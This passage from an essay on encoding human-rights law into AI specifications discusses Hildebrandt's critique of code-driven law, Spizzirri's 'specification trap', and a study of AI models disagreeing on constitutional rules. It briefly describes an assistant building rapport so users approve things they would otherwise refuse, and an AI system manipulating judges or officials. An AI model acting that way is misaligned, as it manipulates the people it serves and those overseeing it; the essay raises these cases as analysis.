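Hildebrandt has a more basic objection to *code-driven law*, her term for legal norms or policies written as computer code. With an ordinary statute, a legislature enacts a text, officials apply it, and courts make the final decision on what it means. People can contest the official interpretation because natural language allows more than one. Programmers have to choose one meaning beforehand, which merges enactment, interpretation and application into a single step. Hildebrandt says such code "scales the past", because it repeats what earlier decisions contained, and freezes the future, because it can't adapt to circumstances its programmers did not foresee. Adding exceptions only produces a longer decision tree, which will always lag behind events.

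This objection is strongest when the code replaces the legal text. A verified specification can leave Article 3 in ordinary language, so that judges can still reinterpret it and engineers can add a new, dated version of the specification. Hildebrandt accepts that the output of such systems can still be challenged in court as long as they are under the rule of law. But she expects so many people to complain that the code has misdescribed them that legislatures will be tempted to restrict appeals. A certificate would strengthen this temptation, because a minister could tell parliament that appeals against a proven system waste money.

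Judges might also defer to the certificate. Hildebrandt discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges remain fully responsible for their decisions, but she thinks the software's apparent objectivity may strongly influence them. The word "proved" would probably influence judges more than a risk score does, even though the proof does not show that the reading is right.

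Her remedy is *legal protection by design*. Engineers and lawyers should build in an effective right to appeal, a meaningful explanation and a legal justification for the decision, with an independent court to hear complaints. Part of this can itself become a formal rule. For the border system, let Notified mean that the state has given $x$ a written decision with reasons and a usable way to appeal, and let $d$ be a number of days:

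$$\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Notified}(x,t-d)$$

If $d$ were set at 30, the two Bangladeshi men would have had longer to appeal than they had in the transit zone. Under the rule, cases keep reaching the courts whichever reading of "adequate" the engineers have fixed. The rule does not help the refugee at the foreign airport, and a judge still has to decide whether someone who speaks no Hungarian can use an appeal.

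### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further, arguing that no formal statement of values can by itself keep a very capable AI system aligned with those values, even if people keep updating it. He gives three reasons. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Human values are plural and share no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And an AI system changes the world its encoded concepts have to apply to. He adds that each problem blocks the solutions to the others, so continual updating only produces "a moving trap".

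His best example is an assistant trained to ask for a user's approval before it acts. Over time it builds such a rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The concept of consent that the developers encoded can't distinguish these approvals from free consent, because nobody had drawn that distinction at the time.

The first two reasons have less force against human rights than against values that a system learns from behaviour. A treaty already states what governments ought to do, so nobody has to derive the norm from data, although one can still ask why it should bind an AI developer. A ban on torture also doesn't require a scale for comparing torture with everything else. Qualified rights do require weighing, but judges routinely weigh them without settling the philosophical dispute about pluralism.

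The charge that revision only creates a moving trap also seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to human law. A court's reading is a statement of what a right requires at a given date, and for centuries later events have overtaken such readings and later judges have revised them. Spizzirri may not mind this reply, since he claims only to have found a limit on what specifications can achieve. He also admits that his preferred alternative, letting an AI system develop values through interaction, still requires people to specify the conditions and has its own risks.

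These replies do not refute his point that systems change their surroundings. Suppose asylum-seekers learn which phrases the border software counts as specific evidence of risk. Smugglers start coaching their customers to use them, and officials stop believing anyone who does. Within a few years, the predicate no longer picks out the people it was meant to protect. An engineer who watches only for new court judgments would miss this, because there have been none.

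### What a fixed reading gives people

People dealing with an authority need to know what it will do. If a migration office publishes the exact rule it will apply for the next three years, an asylum lawyer can tell her client which documents to find.

A rule in ordinary language doesn't provide this certainty, even if its text never changes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open AI models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The models first applied all the rules to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of these, in over 85 per cent. One of the two required a reply to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection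 against discrimination.

The researchers then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by *entropy*. If $P(y)$ is the share of models that give the answer $y$,

$$D=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

which is zero when all five agree, about 0.72 for a split of four to one, and about 0.97 for three to two. They compared judgments made without guidance to judgments under 12 interpretive instructions modelled on legal ones, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The benefit varied, and for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, few of the instructions helped.

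The 85 per cent figure probably overstates how difficult equality is as a legal concept. A single dissenting model counts as disagreement, and many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the models may have differed on whether a reply about a spreadsheet, for example, has to mention it. Newer models may agree more, and five models can agree on a wrong answer. Still, the result shows that a company can change how its rules apply by switching models, even if the wording stays the same, so fixing the text is not enough to fix a reading.

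He and colleagues accept that broad standards may suit an uncertain future better than rigid rules, provided that institutions guard against misinterpretation. Courts have appeals and precedent for this purpose, but He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in the usual methods of training AI on written principles.

Fixed definitions also help with equal treatment. A more detailed definition of "adequate" would have brought the two officials in the invented migration office closer to agreement. But if the definition is wrong, everyone is treated equally badly, and Hildebrandt points out that equality also means treating unequal cases differently. A fixed rule can't do this if its symbols don't represent the relevant difference.

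The strongest practical benefit of a fixed rule may be the record it leaves. After *Goodwin*, a certified registry that kept its records could have listed everyone it had refused since 1990, so that the government could write to them. No such list would exist if officials had refused people for varying and unrecorded reasons. Once somebody has recognised a consistent error, it is easier to find and repair, and this partly makes up for the cases that never reach a court.

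### Pressure on the interpreters

A fixed reading can also protect a right while its interpreters are under pressure. Whether or not the governments' campaign and the Chişinău Declaration influenced the judgments of November 2026, a specification fixed in 2024 would have stayed the same. But a ministry that can pressure a court can more easily order its own software supplier to change the specification. Fixing the reading therefore protects the right only if changes require a public procedure that the ministry doesn't control.

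The same reasoning applies to the danger, which Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise, that an AI system could manipulate its judges. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models influenced the opinions of people who wrote, searched or talked with them, and judges and their staff can use these tools too. If the reading is fixed, persuading the judges in Strasbourg does not change what the system may do until the next edition. But fixing the reading does not protect the official who decides whether to enter "adequate", and a manipulative system could probably influence that official more easily than 17 judges.

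### For a term or for good

Suppose a regulator fixes a reading for three years and has to review it before the term ends. The Court took 16 years to move from *Rees* to *Goodwin*, so a fixed term would have added at most three years to the delay, provided that the complaints still reached Strasbourg. A permanent specification would have kept the 1986 reading in *Rees* even after the Court abandoned it. The claim that some readings will need revising is therefore only a weak argument against a short term, though it is a strong one against a permanent specification.

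The loss of cases can also undermine a fixed term. If the system has closed the route to court, reviewers who consult only the case-law will find no complaints and may conclude that the reading is sound. They need to look at refused requests, abandoned applications and reports from people the system turned away. If they compare practice in other states, they also need to know which of those states use the same software.

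Hildebrandt's objection to choosing one meaning in advance and her worry about restricted appeals both apply from the first day, however long the term. Spizzirri would regard the three-yearly review as another moving trap. But his point about changing surroundings is much weaker if reviewers have to check whether each predicate still applies to the right people.

Predictability, equal treatment and a usable record require a reading to stay the same for a known period, and three years can be enough. A permanent reading protects better against pressure, because governments and others who want a weaker rule will prepare for a review if they know its date. Permanence therefore best suits prohibitions like the one on birching, which compete with no other right.

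A fixed term also needs a procedure for urgent judgments. If the Court widened a right in the second month of a three-year term, a certified system could keep violating it for another 34 months. The regulator could adopt each final Grand Chamber judgment immediately, but then any successful pressure on the Court would immediately change the specification too. It could instead immediately adopt judgments that widen a right and leave those that narrow one until the scheduled review, when it would have to give public reasons for accepting them.

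Under that arrangement, a Polish migration office would have added the screening for vulnerable people in November 2026 and kept the 2019 assessment for the rest of the term. The photo agency couldn't use two timetables, because expanding privacy rights also restricts press freedom.
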